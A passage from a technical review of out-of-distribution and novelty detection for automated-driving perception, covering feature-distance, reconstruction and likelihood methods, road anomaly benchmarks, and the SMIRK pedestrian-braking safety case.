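A point 4 units from the mean scores 16 ÷ 4 = 4 if it lies along the first axis and 16 ÷ 1 = 16 if it lies along the second. If the features follow a normal distribution, about 13.5% of ordinary images score above 4 and 0.03% score above 16. A threshold of 6 would flag about 5% of ordinary images, and it would flag the point that scores 16 but not the one that scores 4. An unknown object whose features are 0.2 units from the mean along each axis scores 0.05, so the detector would not flag it, however strange it looks to a person.

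Real features often do not follow a normal distribution. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein link the Mahalanobis method's uneven results across networks to large differences in the length of the feature vectors. Scaling every vector to the same length helped considerably.

Nearest-neighbour scores do not assume a normal distribution, but the car has to store and search many training features. For example, suppose one feature is −3 for a sign in daylight and +3 for the same sign at night. The class mean is 0, where there are no training images. An unknown object at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, but it is 3 units from its nearest neighbour, so a nearest-neighbour detector could flag it.

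### How an unknown object gets familiar features

Both distances fail if the network gives an unknown object the same features as a known one. This can easily happen, because training rewards a network only for telling its own classes apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks to 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Fur, legs and ears are enough to separate a cat from a truck, so training didn't require the network to learn what separates a cat from a dog. The dogs' features almost completely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

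*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) makes this argument mathematically. It proves that supervised training on data from a single domain, such as one type of medical scan, leaves no information in the features about what marks an image as belonging to that domain. Real networks probably retain some of this information, since many detectors do much better than chance. The paper's remedy is to add features from a network that preserves information about the domain.

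Even when the features do contain the difference, a distance-based detector can miss it. Suppose a network has 500 independent features, and an unknown object is unusual in only one of them, by three standard deviations. That adds about 9 to D² on average. But D² for ordinary images averages 500, with a standard deviation of about 32, so the detector will rarely flag the object.

Li and colleagues measured both problems on ImageNet classifiers. They trained a linear classifier on features from both ordinary and OOD images to estimate how much information the features contained. A developer cannot do this for unknown inputs. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder OOD sets from ordinary images. The researchers then kept only the combinations of features that worked best for a given OOD set. This raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average,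 but the best combinations for one OOD set made detection worse on others. Li and colleagues call the linear classifier's remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a non-linear detector might separate features that a linear one cannot.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder compresses an image into fewer numbers and rebuilds it from them. If it learns only from ordinary images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones less accurately. SelfOracle, one of the monitors in Grewal and colleagues' comparison, uses this reconstruction error, and so does the novelty detector in the SMIRK braking system.

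Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, added a second output branch to a segmentation network, which rebuilds the camera image from the network's internal features. They trained it on 2,392 simulated street scenes at dawn. The test set had 1,775 other dawn scenes and 13,921 scenes in different conditions, including fog, rain, night and winter. They converted the mean squared error (MSE) into a peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

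PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 ÷ MSE)

A lower PSNR means a worse copy. Most dawn scenes scored between 18 and 22 decibels and most of the others between 13 and 20, so no threshold could separate single images cleanly. Averages over 50 consecutive images separated the two groups completely, but collecting that many takes ten seconds at the simulation's five images a second. Like Fraunhofer IESE's batch check, this method is therefore suited to detecting changes in the weather but not sudden obstacles.

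Averaging over pixels also hides small objects. The images were 1,280 by 768 pixels, so an object 50 pixels square fills about 0.25% of the image. Even if its reconstruction error were ten times the average, the image's PSNR would drop by only about 0.1 decibels. An autoencoder may also rebuild an unfamiliar object quite well if its parts are familiar. For example, the roof of an overturned truck is a pale surface with straight edges, like many others in street scenes.

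### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model estimates the probability density p(x) of the training images, and a detector can use it to flag images with a low density. This method can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues showed that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) cites several other papers that found likelihood unreliable for detecting novelty.

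One reason is that an image can have a high density without being typical. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose a model treats them as independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Nearly all images drawn from this model have a squared length close to 3,072. A uniform grey image, with every number at 0, has a squared length of 0 and about e¹⁵³⁶ times the density of those images. A likelihood detector would rate it as extremely familiar, although the model would almost never generate one like it.

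Several proposed remedies compare an image's likelihood with another quantity, such as its complexity or its likelihood under a second, "background" model. *The Signal in the Noise* objects that complexity estimates can be arbitrary and that background models need OOD training data. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend likelihood ratios as a principled method. The ratio compares an input's probability under the novel distribution with its probability under the ordinary one.

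Beating a perfect model of the ordinary inputs at novelty detection requires knowing something about the novel inputs in advance, as a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows. Ordinary inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and novel inputs with mean 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary inputs assigns −2 and 2 the same novelty score and has an AUROC of about 0.86. Scoring larger numbers as more novel gives 0.92, because it ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio. But if the novel inputs have mean −2 instead, that rule's AUROC drops to 0.08, while the perfect model's stays at 0.86.

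### The same detector on a retrained network

Scores that use a network's outputs or features depend on its weights, which change whenever developers retrain it. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) examined how much this dependence matters in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), saved a version every ten epochs, and tested three detectors on each version: maximum softmax probability and the more elaborate ODIN and OpenMax.

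The table gives the AUROC of maximum softmax probability for the most accurate version of each network. The OOD images were small photographs from Tiny ImageNet, pictures of house numbers, and random noise.

| Network | Tiny ImageNet | House numbers | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| VGG16 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Wide ResNet-40 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

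The four networks gave similar results on Tiny ImageNet, but on random noise the detector on VGG16 did worse than chance. ODIN did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.06. Henriksson and colleagues explain that the noise stimulated this network more strongly than its training images did. The problem did not occur in versions of VGG16 with accuracy between 85% and 92%, but it appeared in later, more accurate versions.

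On Tiny ImageNet, detection generally improved almost linearly with the networks' accuracy. But late versions whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point differed in AUROC by as much as 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 20% on house numbers. Poor tuning cannot explain all of this variation, because the AUROC of maximum softmax probability, which has nothing to tune, varied too.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is a larger study of how training affects detection. It covers 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers, all ResNet-50 networks trained with different methods. Detection tended to improve with classification accuracy up to the standard network's 76% (a rank correlation of 0.38), but above that the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). Some methods that raise accuracy, such as blending training images, made the outputs for ordinary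 and OOD images overlap more.

Developers therefore cannot reuse a detector's results from one version of a network in the safety case for the next. They need to repeat the tests for F1 and F2 after every retraining, even if the new network is as accurate as the old one.

### Near and far novelty

Some kinds of novelty are much easier to detect than others. The OpenOOD benchmark of Zhang and colleagues sorts its OOD test sets into near and far. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, photographs of other objects are near, while digits, textures and scenery are far. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied to sort OOD sets this way, so Zhang and colleagues sorted them by how hard they were to detect. Any gap between near and far results on ImageNet therefore results partly from the sorting. Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods, and none was best on every dataset.

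*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results on these sets and adds a harder set, testing 21 detectors on eight ImageNet classifiers. For each set and metric, the table shows the best detector's result with EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight classifiers.

| OOD test set | OpenOOD group | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | Far | 1.2% | 0.998 |
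| OpenImage-O | Far | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| Textures | Far | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| NINCO | Near | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| SSB-hard | Near | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Not included | 65.0% | 0.842 |

These figures are optimistic, because a developer cannot choose the best detector for inputs nobody has seen. However, some of the older sets contain objects from ImageNet's own classes, and correctly accepting one counts as a miss. This may partly explain why Textures, a far set, has a higher miss rate than NINCO, a near set whose creators checked every image.

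Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish originally labeled as an electric ray. These images are unusually hard because people once mistook them for known classes, so 65% is not an estimate of how often a detector would miss an unknown object on the road. But a car's most dangerous unknown inputs may well be similar lookalikes, such as a strange vehicle that resembles an ordinary one.

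Features from large pretrained models help only a little on this set. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from huge collections of unlabeled images, and Rozumnyi and colleagues trained only a final linear layer on ImageNet for each. With the best detector for each classifier, the miss rate was 64.4% for DINOv3, the lowest of the eight classifiers, and 68.7% for DINOv2. It was 80.2% for ResNet-50, which has less than 1% of DINOv3's parameters.

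Li and colleagues also found slow progress on another set of OOD images. They trained a linear classifier on examples of the images it was meant to detect, but even with DINOv2's largest model, its error (1 − AUROC) was more than 5%. Ordinary detectors, which were not trained on such examples, did worse.

Vision-language models can compare an image with any written label, so a detector can flag an image that matches the names of unknown things better than the names of known classes. In a test by Rozumnyi and colleagues, the best such model had a miss rate of 71.8% when it used only the known names. Adding about 19,600 names, which a language model generated by listing 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class, cut the miss rate to 51.3%. Using the correct names of the unknown objects cut it to 6.0%.

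The model's features held most of the information needed to tell these objects apart, and the main obstacle was not having the right names. Engineers could add "overturned truck" to a car's list today, but that would make overturned trucks a foreseen hazard. The safety case would still need evidence about objects that nobody thought to list.

### What a detector can learn from ordinary data

Fang and colleagues (2022) examined the limits of OOD detection mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They assume that the detector trains only on ordinary examples but must then handle a mixture of ordinary and OOD inputs. They call the task learnable if, with enough training data, the detector's expected error approaches the lowest achievable by any detector in a chosen family. This must hold for every combination of ordinary and OOD distributions under consideration.

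If those combinations include overlapping distributions, where some inputs could be either ordinary or OOD, the task is not learnable except in trivial cases. Suppose two cities have identical ordinary traffic, but unknown objects resemble vans in one and buses in the other. The training data are the same, so a learning method produces the same detector for both cities. That detector cannot be the best for both, because the best detector would be stricter about vans in the first city and about buses in the second.

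Even without overlap, the task remains unlearnable if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the family of detectors has a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many inputs the family can label in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size normally have such a limit.

Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which the task is learnable, for example when the number of possible inputs is finite, the distributions do not overlap and the family of detectors is rich enough. Digital camera images are finite in number, so a detector could accept the images it saw in training and flag all others. However, it would need to train on nearly every ordinary image, which is more than any developer could collect. With any feasible amount of data, the car would raise a false alarm at almost every frame.

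These theorems rule out a general guarantee, but a particular detector may still do well on particular inputs. A safety case can therefore rely on tests if it limits its claim to the kinds of novelty those tests covered.

### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues go further and argue that using classifiers trained only on ordinary data to detect OOD inputs is fundamentally misguided. Output scores measure whether the network is unsure which known label to choose, and feature distances measure whether its internal features are unusual. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution. The dogs with cat-like features and the ordinary photographs with several valid labels are cases where these measures don't match that probability.

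They also criticize several common remedies. A Bayesian model's uncertainty about its weights (epistemic uncertainty) shrinks as training data accumulate, even though the world still contains unknown objects. In a small experiment with three classes, more data made epistemic uncertainty worse at detecting OOD images. Adding an "unknown" class to the network worked only when the unknown test images resembled the examples used in training.

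Another remedy, *outlier exposure*, trains the network to give low-confidence predictions on sample OOD images. In tests by Li and colleagues, it improved detection on most of the datasets with new classes, but it reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under changed conditions. For a car, that could mean better detection of strange objects but more misread signs in fog. Developers who use it should therefore repeat the perception tests as well as the detector tests.

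Li and colleagues' linear classifier, which had seen OOD examples, did better than ordinary detectors. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) independently measured a similar gap while auditing a detector that tracks how a network reacts when parts of it are switched off. Across 19 test settings with documents, text and images, a classifier trained with OOD labels separated OOD inputs with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and detectors without those labels could not match it. Balachandran also found that a faulty test can make a detector look much worse than it is. In one document benchmark, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, worse than chance. The benchmark treated memos as the unknown class, but both the network's training data and the detector's reference data included memos. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Balachandran checked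 24 standard pairs of datasets and found no sign that this flaw is common.

These scores can be useful even though, as Li and colleagues rightly argue, they do not measure novelty itself. The detector that missed just 1.2% of the iNaturalist plants used only the classifier's features and logits. Their argument does undermine generalizing from such a result to all unknown inputs. A developer who has tested a detector on fallen trees and loose animals has evidence for F1 in those cases, but would need a separate reason to expect the same detection rate for an overturned trailer.

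## Detecting unknown objects in road scenes

The detectors tested on ImageNet give one score to a whole photograph, in which the unknown object is usually the main subject. A road scene is mostly road, buildings and sky, and an unknown object in it may cover only a few pixels or return only a few lidar points. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *ReinSeg*, tested a detector on Spotting the Unexpected (STU), a benchmark of lidar scans with unexpected objects on the road. Only 87,499 of its 194 million test points, or about one in 2,200, belong to such objects. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary points therefore flags about 22 ordinary points for every anomalous point in the data.

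Object detectors are trained to treat everything outside their known classes as background, so they may give an unknown object no box and therefore no score, as happens with a missed pedestrian.

### Scenes, pixels and objects

A monitor can score the whole scene, each pixel or each box, and the choice limits what a safety case can claim.

| Level | What gets a score | Claim it could support | What it leaves open |
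|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | The whole image | The monitor flags fog, darkness or a damaged camera | Small unknown objects in an ordinary scene |
| Pixel or lidar point | Every pixel or point | The monitor flags unfamiliar areas on the road ahead | How many separate objects it misses |
| Object | Every box the detector draws | The monitor flags boxes with wrong labels | Objects without a box |

Developers cannot reliably score a whole scene by averaging its pixel scores. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, tested this with two segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, U3HS and P2F. They used each network's average pixel uncertainty to separate Cityscapes images from the fog, rain, snow and night scenes of ACDC. The AUROC was 0.30 for U3HS and 0.45 for P2F, both worse than chance. A detector that modelled how the training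 images were distributed in U3HS's feature space reached 0.999.

That detector did much worse on light fog. Its AUROC was 0.68 with artificial fog that limits visibility to roughly 600 metres, compared with 0.985 at roughly 150 metres. Light fog can affect how well the networks find unknown objects, although Schmidt and colleagues consider it less critical because it hardly affects how well they segment known classes. When the researchers added the same light fog to images of small obstacles on roads, U3HS had to flag 45% of ordinary pixels to find 95% of the obstacle pixels, up from 26% without fog. The scene detector's AUROC on these images was only 0.61. P2F was barely affected, so the problem depends on the network. A safety case that relies on a scene monitor to switch off a pixel monitor in bad conditions needs results from testing the two together.

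### Unknown objects and missing boxes

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa et al., 2025) argues that the usual benchmark for monitors that flag an object detector's wrong boxes has two faults. Researchers train a detector on Pascal VOC, which has 20 everyday classes, or on the driving dataset BDD100K. They then run it on photographs from COCO and Open Images that are supposed to contain none of the training classes. The benchmark counts every box the detector draws in these photographs as an error that the monitor should flag.

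The first fault is that some photographs contain known classes, such as people and dining tables, so a correct box around a person counts as an error. Suppose this applies to 20% of the boxes in the test photographs. A monitor that perfectly separates wrong boxes from right ones would do no better than chance on these, so its AUROC would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Removing the photographs that contain known classes would raise it to 1. The memos in Balachandran's document benchmark were a similar fault, with a much larger effect on the score. The fault can also inflate a monitor's score. A monitor that reacts to the style of the photographs would flag the people too, and the benchmark would count these false alarms as correct.

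The second fault is that AUROC and FPR95 leave out objects that the detector draws no box around. Faster R-CNN, trained on BDD100K, drew no box in 59% of the Open Images photographs. Its AUROC therefore covered only the other 41%, and even there a box might surround something other than the unknown object.

Montoya and colleagues removed the photographs with known classes, partly by hand, and added new photographs. They set the monitors' thresholds to accept 95% of ordinary boxes and counted how many of the labelled unknown objects each monitor found. For detectors trained on Pascal VOC, the monitors found about 14% of the unknown objects, such as foxes and zebras, that resembled known classes. For detectors trained on BDD100K, where the unknown objects were less similar to the known classes, monitors based on the network's outputs found about 3% and those based on its features found about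 9%.

The monitors missed about 86 of every 100 similar unknown objects and between 91 and 97 of every 100 dissimilar ones. They also flagged one ordinary box in 20, which would average one false alarm per image in a street scene with 20 boxes per image.

Unknown objects that resembled known ones were easier to find here, because the detectors were more likely to draw a box around them. The detectors were also more likely to give them a known label. AUROC and FPR95 barely showed this difference. With image classifiers, by contrast, such objects are usually harder to detect.

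The miss rates do not transfer directly to the road, since COCO and Open Images contain everyday photographs, with objects such as spoons that a driving detector does not need to detect. Developers can also lower the detector's own confidence threshold, which produces more boxes but also more false ones. The results are still strong evidence against using a high AUROC for boxes to support F1. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses the gap more directly by trying to detect when an object detector has missed a safety-critical object.

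### How the road benchmarks are built and scored

Pixel-level benchmarks avoid the missing boxes because every pixel gets a score. They differ in where the unknown objects come from.

| Benchmark | Scenes | What counts as unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Real streets where researchers placed small objects on the road | The placed objects |
| Fishyscapes | Selected Lost and Found images, and Cityscapes images with pasted objects | The placed or pasted objects |
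| StreetHazards | Computer-generated streets | Unusual objects added to the simulation |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 100 images of full street scenes | Anything outside the 19 Cityscapes classes |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 327 images of the road ahead | Anything that makes part of the road undrivable |
| STU | Real drives recorded with lidar and eight cameras | Unexpected objects on the road |

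Simulation and pasting make it easy to produce many examples, but a detector may learn to react to the edges or lighting of a pasted object. Real scenes avoid this problem but are expensive to stage and label, so the sets are small. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) uses a "void" label for ambiguous areas, such as those where a street looks so different from Cityscapes that annotators cannot tell whether a known class applies.

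Most results use average precision (AP) and FPR95, with anomalous pixels as the positive class. AP is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged as the threshold is lowered. Random scores give an AP about equal to the share of anomalous pixels, which would be 0.05% for the points in STU. AP is therefore much more sensitive than AUROC to false alarms when anomalies are rare.

Both metrics pool the pixels of all objects, so large objects count for more. Suppose a test set contains a trailer covering 100,000 pixels and ten bricks covering 400 pixels each. A detector that finds the whole trailer and none of the bricks finds 96% of the anomalous pixels but misses 10 of the 11 objects.

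SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also has scores for connected regions. One measures how well the predicted region overlaps each true object, with an adjustment so that a prediction covering two neighbouring objects does not lose marks for it. Another measures how accurate the predicted regions are. The F1 score combines missed objects and false regions:

F1 = 2 × found ÷ (2 × found + missed + false)

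Evaluators compute F1 at several overlap requirements and average the results. If a detector finds eight of ten obstacles and adds four false regions, its F1 is 16 ÷ 22, or 0.73. A safety case needs the two misses for F2 and the four false regions for F3, so it should report them separately. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (2024) favors the region scores over AP and FPR95 because using a detector in practice requires choosing a threshold.

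*Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) argues that video suits the task of segmenting road obstacles better than single images, since an anomaly in one frame will probably appear in the next frames too. It adapts SAM 2, a large general-purpose segmentation model, to find anomalies consistently over time. Developers could also use video to measure how far away an obstacle is when the monitor starts flagging it steadily. This would be direct evidence for F4, which single images cannot provide.

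### The best results in 2025 and 2026

Detection has improved greatly on the camera benchmarks. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) compares its method with published results. The table shows the share of ordinary pixels each method flags when it finds 95% of the anomalous ones. RoadAnomaly is an older set of unusual road scenes.

| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
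|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL (2022) | 40.8% | 12.7% | 44.6% | – |
| RbA (2023) | 11.6% | 0.5% | 6.9% | 6.3% |
| UNO (2024) | 2.0% | 0.2% | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| OoDDINO (2025) | 7.7% | 0.05% | 4.8% | – |
| PixOOD (2026) | 54.3% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| LARAD (2026) | 2.5% | 0.07% | 4.0% | 11.6% |

No method was best on every benchmark. PixOOD had by far the lowest false alarm rate on Lost and Found, but its rate was about 100 times as high on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track. LARAD did well on both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks and much worse on Lost and Found. Mu and colleagues attribute the worse result to LARAD's reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles.

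LARAD relies on layout because many hazards look familiar. A traffic cone is normal at the roadside but dangerous in the middle of a lane, where a detector that reacts only to strange textures may overlook it. Mu and colleagues cut background objects out of Cityscapes images and pasted them onto the road, then trained LARAD on more than 6,000 such images, along with other synthetic anomalies. Adding these images raised its AP on RoadAnomaly from 92.1% to 94.1%. Pasting is a good way to cover known objects in the wrong place, but it means part of LARAD's performance comes from examples its designers chose. LARAD also flagged distant mountains, which the training scenes did not contain.

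Lidar results are much weaker. On STU, the ReinSeg detector of Zhang and colleagues combines lidar with images from eight cameras and reaches an AP of 35.7%, compared with 27.5% for LIDO, an earlier lidar-only method. Its AUROC of 0.97 is misleadingly high. At the threshold that finds 95% of anomalous points, it also flags 10.6% of ordinary ones. An average scan has about 99,000 points, of which 45 are anomalous. ReinSeg finds about 42 of these but also flags about 10,500 ordinary points, nearly all on the road surface, which is about 250 false points for every true one.

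These numbers do not measure how many objects ReinSeg misses. The two or three missed points per scan could lie on the edges of objects it has found, or they could be the only points on a distant object. The car would also need to group the flagged points into objects before a braking system could use them.

The uncertainty methods described earlier did worse on STU. The better of two deep ensembles had an AP of 6.9%, and the better of two Monte Carlo dropout methods had 1.4%.

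The ReinSeg experiments also show that AP alone can be misleading. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the lidar network together with the camera part instead of keeping it fixed, AP rose to 40.0%, but the share of ordinary points flagged at the 95% threshold rose to 51.8%. Most of ReinSeg's advantage over LIDO in false alarms came from adapting the lidar network to ordinary scans from the same benchmark, which cut the rate from 34.9% to 12.9% without the cameras. This is encouraging for developers, who can easily record ordinary drives with their own sensors.

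### Rejecting segmentation outputs in new places

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, asked how much perception output a monitor has to reject to keep errors within a limit. For three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, they measured the Mahalanobis distance between each pixel's class scores and the typical scores for its predicted class. The monitor rejected pixels whose distance exceeded a threshold. In their example safety requirement, the monitor had to keep at least half of the pixels, with an error of at most 15% on those it kept. They defined error as 1 minus the IoU between predicted and labelled regions.

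The table gives results for two of the networks, PSPNet and a version of DeepLab with a ResNet-101 backbone.

| Test images | DeepLab: error before rejection | DeepLab: pixels kept at 15% error | PSPNet: error before rejection | PSPNet: pixels kept at 15% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 19% | 98.7% | 18% | 99.2% |
| KITTI-360 validation (Karlsruhe) | 25% | 93.5% | 27% | 86.2% |
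| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 31% | 42.7% | 41% | 0.3% |
| BDD100K (United States) | 43% | 0.6% | 53% | 0.1% |
| BDD100K (Israel) | 43% | 0.1% | 55% | 0.2% |

In Karlsruhe, the monitor cut DeepLab's error from 25% to 15% by rejecting 6.5% of the pixels. On American roads, it had to reject more than 99% of the pixels to reach 15%. Keeping half the pixels there would have left an error of 28.6%. On several datasets, a stricter threshold increased PSPNet's error, because the monitor rejected correct pixels before wrong ones.

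These results are optimistic because Henriksson and colleagues varied the threshold separately for each image, between its smallest and largest distance, which they acknowledge is infeasible in a moving car. Finding the point where the error reaches 15% also requires the correct labels. A car arriving in the United States could do neither, and would presumably keep using a threshold set on German images. The study does not show how many errors would then go unflagged.

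Some of the measured error may come from the datasets. A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes, and many BDD100K images have a different camera angle. The tests also used the 19 classes the networks knew, so they cover familiar objects in new places, not unknown objects such as overturned trailers. Even so, reporting the error together with the share of output kept is more useful to a safety engineer than AUROC. In the doctoral thesis that includes the study, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, Henriksson (2023) recommends using this trade-off to set safety requirements for neural networks.

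### A monitor developed with Volvo Cars

In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, Chen and Wang (2025) built a monitor for a small version of the YOLOv5 object detector. The monitor takes features from inside the detector and measures their Euclidean distance from the centre of the training data. If the distance is too large, the system reports the image instead of passing it on for detection. Reusing the detector's features keeps the extra computation low, and the monitor does not depend on bounding boxes. But it gives each image a single score, so it flags unusual scenes rather than individual objects.

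Chen and Wang trained the detector on 32,608 images from CARLA, a driving simulator. To test the monitor, they added two kinds of noise, at more than 20 levels, to simulated street scenes. As the noise increased, the distance score rose and the detector's bounding boxes got worse, which supports F1 for noisy images.

The evidence for a threshold is weaker. Scenes from one simulated town scored about 180 to 200, those from other towns 220 to 260, and unrelated COCO photographs 260 to 280. Chen and Wang chose a threshold of about 240, so some scenes from the other towns were flagged as unfamiliar. But the detector was trained on images from seven CARLA maps. If these included the other towns, many of those flags were false alarms.

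The thesis reports that the monitor improved the detector's mean IoU by 24.6% on noisy images with scores close to the threshold (235 to 245). Removing the flagged images raised the mean IoU from 0.0284 to 0.0354, where 1 is a perfect overlap. The detector was nearly useless on these images with or without the monitor, so the percentage is weak evidence of safety. Chen and Wang did not test on real roads, and they list the realism of CARLA and the choice of threshold among the limitations. A safety case could cite the thesis as a reason to try feature distances, but not as evidence that feature distances can detect unknown objects in traffic.

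### Monitors built on vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, and their training data covers many more kinds of object than a driving dataset does. VL4AD uses one to compare image features with written prompts and find anomalous pixels. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. OoDDINO uses Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions, to turn pixel scores into whole objects.

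OoDDINO's results in the table above are good but do not show a general advantage. It had the lowest false alarm rate on the obstacle track, while UNO and LARAD, which do not use Grounding DINO, did better on the anomaly track. Mu and colleagues argue that vision-language models have broad knowledge of objects but no explicit way to represent where they belong, so the models may not distinguish a cone beside the road from one in the lane. The ImageNet tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues showed that these models also depend on having the right names for unknown objects.

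Delay matters for F4, and large models tend to be slow. Mu and colleagues give no time for OoDDINO, but they report 0.28 seconds per image for S2M, which also passes anomaly scores to a large general-purpose model. That model, Segment Anything, is not a vision-language model, so the figure is only a rough guide to how long a two-stage system might take. A car at 60 km/h travels almost five metres in 0.28 seconds, which is nearly a fifth of the 1.5 seconds available in the pedestrian-crossing example. LARAD, a single network, takes 0.07 seconds, and ReinSeg takes 0.05 seconds per lidar scan.

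The LARAD and ReinSeg times come from a powerful desktop graphics card and the S2M time comes from different hardware, so they are not strictly comparable. None is a worst-case time. Mu and colleagues leave tests on the Jetson Orin, a small computer for vehicles and robots, to future work. A developer could avoid the deadline by using a slow vision-language model to search recorded drives for unusual objects. This would improve the training data, but it would not support any claim about flagging objects while driving.

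### Obstacles nobody thought to include

Every benchmark contains only obstacles that somebody chose, staged or came across, and this selection strongly affects results. PixOOD's false alarm rate is 0.5% on Lost and Found but 54.3% on the anomaly track. With a difference this large, neither result can be used to predict how the method will perform on a kind of obstacle that nobody has photographed. Averaging the two would not help, because the average would still depend on which obstacles the organisers picked.

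SegmentMeIfYouCan keeps the correct labels for its test images secret, which makes it harder for developers to tune a detector to them. But developers still know what kinds of objects the benchmark contains and can see which methods score well. Secrecy therefore makes the measured rate more trustworthy for those objects, but gives no reason to apply it to others. A manufacturer could go further and have an independent team, with no contact with the developers, choose the test obstacles. This would be a fairer test of F1, though the team could only choose obstacles it could imagine.

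A test set can also be less varied than its size suggests. The 1,960 lidar scans in the STU test come from only 19 driving sequences, so many scans probably show the same object from slightly different distances. An assessor who treated the scans as 1,960 independent tests would greatly overstate the confidence that the results justify.

The STU test also covers only points between 2.5 and 50 metres from the car. At the braking rate in the pedestrian-crossing example, a car travelling at 120 km/h needs 100 metres to stop, so even a perfect STU score would not show that the car could stop before hitting a trailer lying across a motorway.

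A benchmark result can still support a narrower claim, such as "by day and on dry roads, the monitor flags at least 90% of objects more than 30 centimetres high before the car is within 50 metres of them". Testers could check, and possibly refute, such a claim using many different objects. These would need to vary in shape, colour and material, because a detector that finds every cardboard box of that height may still miss a sheet of clear plastic. To estimate crash risk from the result, the manufacturer would also need to know how often cars encounter such objects, which none of these benchmarks measures.

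## A complete safety case with a novelty detector: the SMIRK braking system

SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system, exists only in a driving simulator, but its developers wrote a complete safety case for its machine learning component, which includes a novelty detector. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) contains the requirements, the test results and the whole argument. *SMIRK* (Socha, Borg and Henriksson, 2022) presents the open-source software. Outsiders can therefore check what the novelty detector added to the safety case and what drawbacks it had.

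### One pedestrian on an empty road

SMIRK's only function is to brake when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A human driver remains in charge of the car. Borg and colleagues chose a minimal ODD: a single-lane country road through open fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

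The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easy to control, since the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

Each hazard led to a safety requirement. The first requires SMIRK to identify pedestrians whenever the radar indicates a collision less than four seconds away. The second requires it to "reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data". The novelty detector, an autoencoder, serves only the second requirement, so it addresses only the false detections among the hazardous errors that goal F covers.

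### From the radar to the brake

Suppose that the car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and a pedestrian is standing in the road ahead.

1. The radar detects an object, and SMIRK computes the time to collision. When this drops below four seconds, here at 60 metres, the software requests the latest camera image.
2. A YOLOv5 object detector searches the image for a pedestrian. If it finds none, SMIRK does not brake.
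3. If it finds one, the software cuts out the part of the image around the detection. The autoencoder compresses this cutout to 1,024 numbers, about a thirtieth of the original amount, and rebuilds it. If the mean squared error of the copy exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as novel and does not brake.
4. A few simple rules check whether the detection makes physical sense. For example, pedestrians do not fly.
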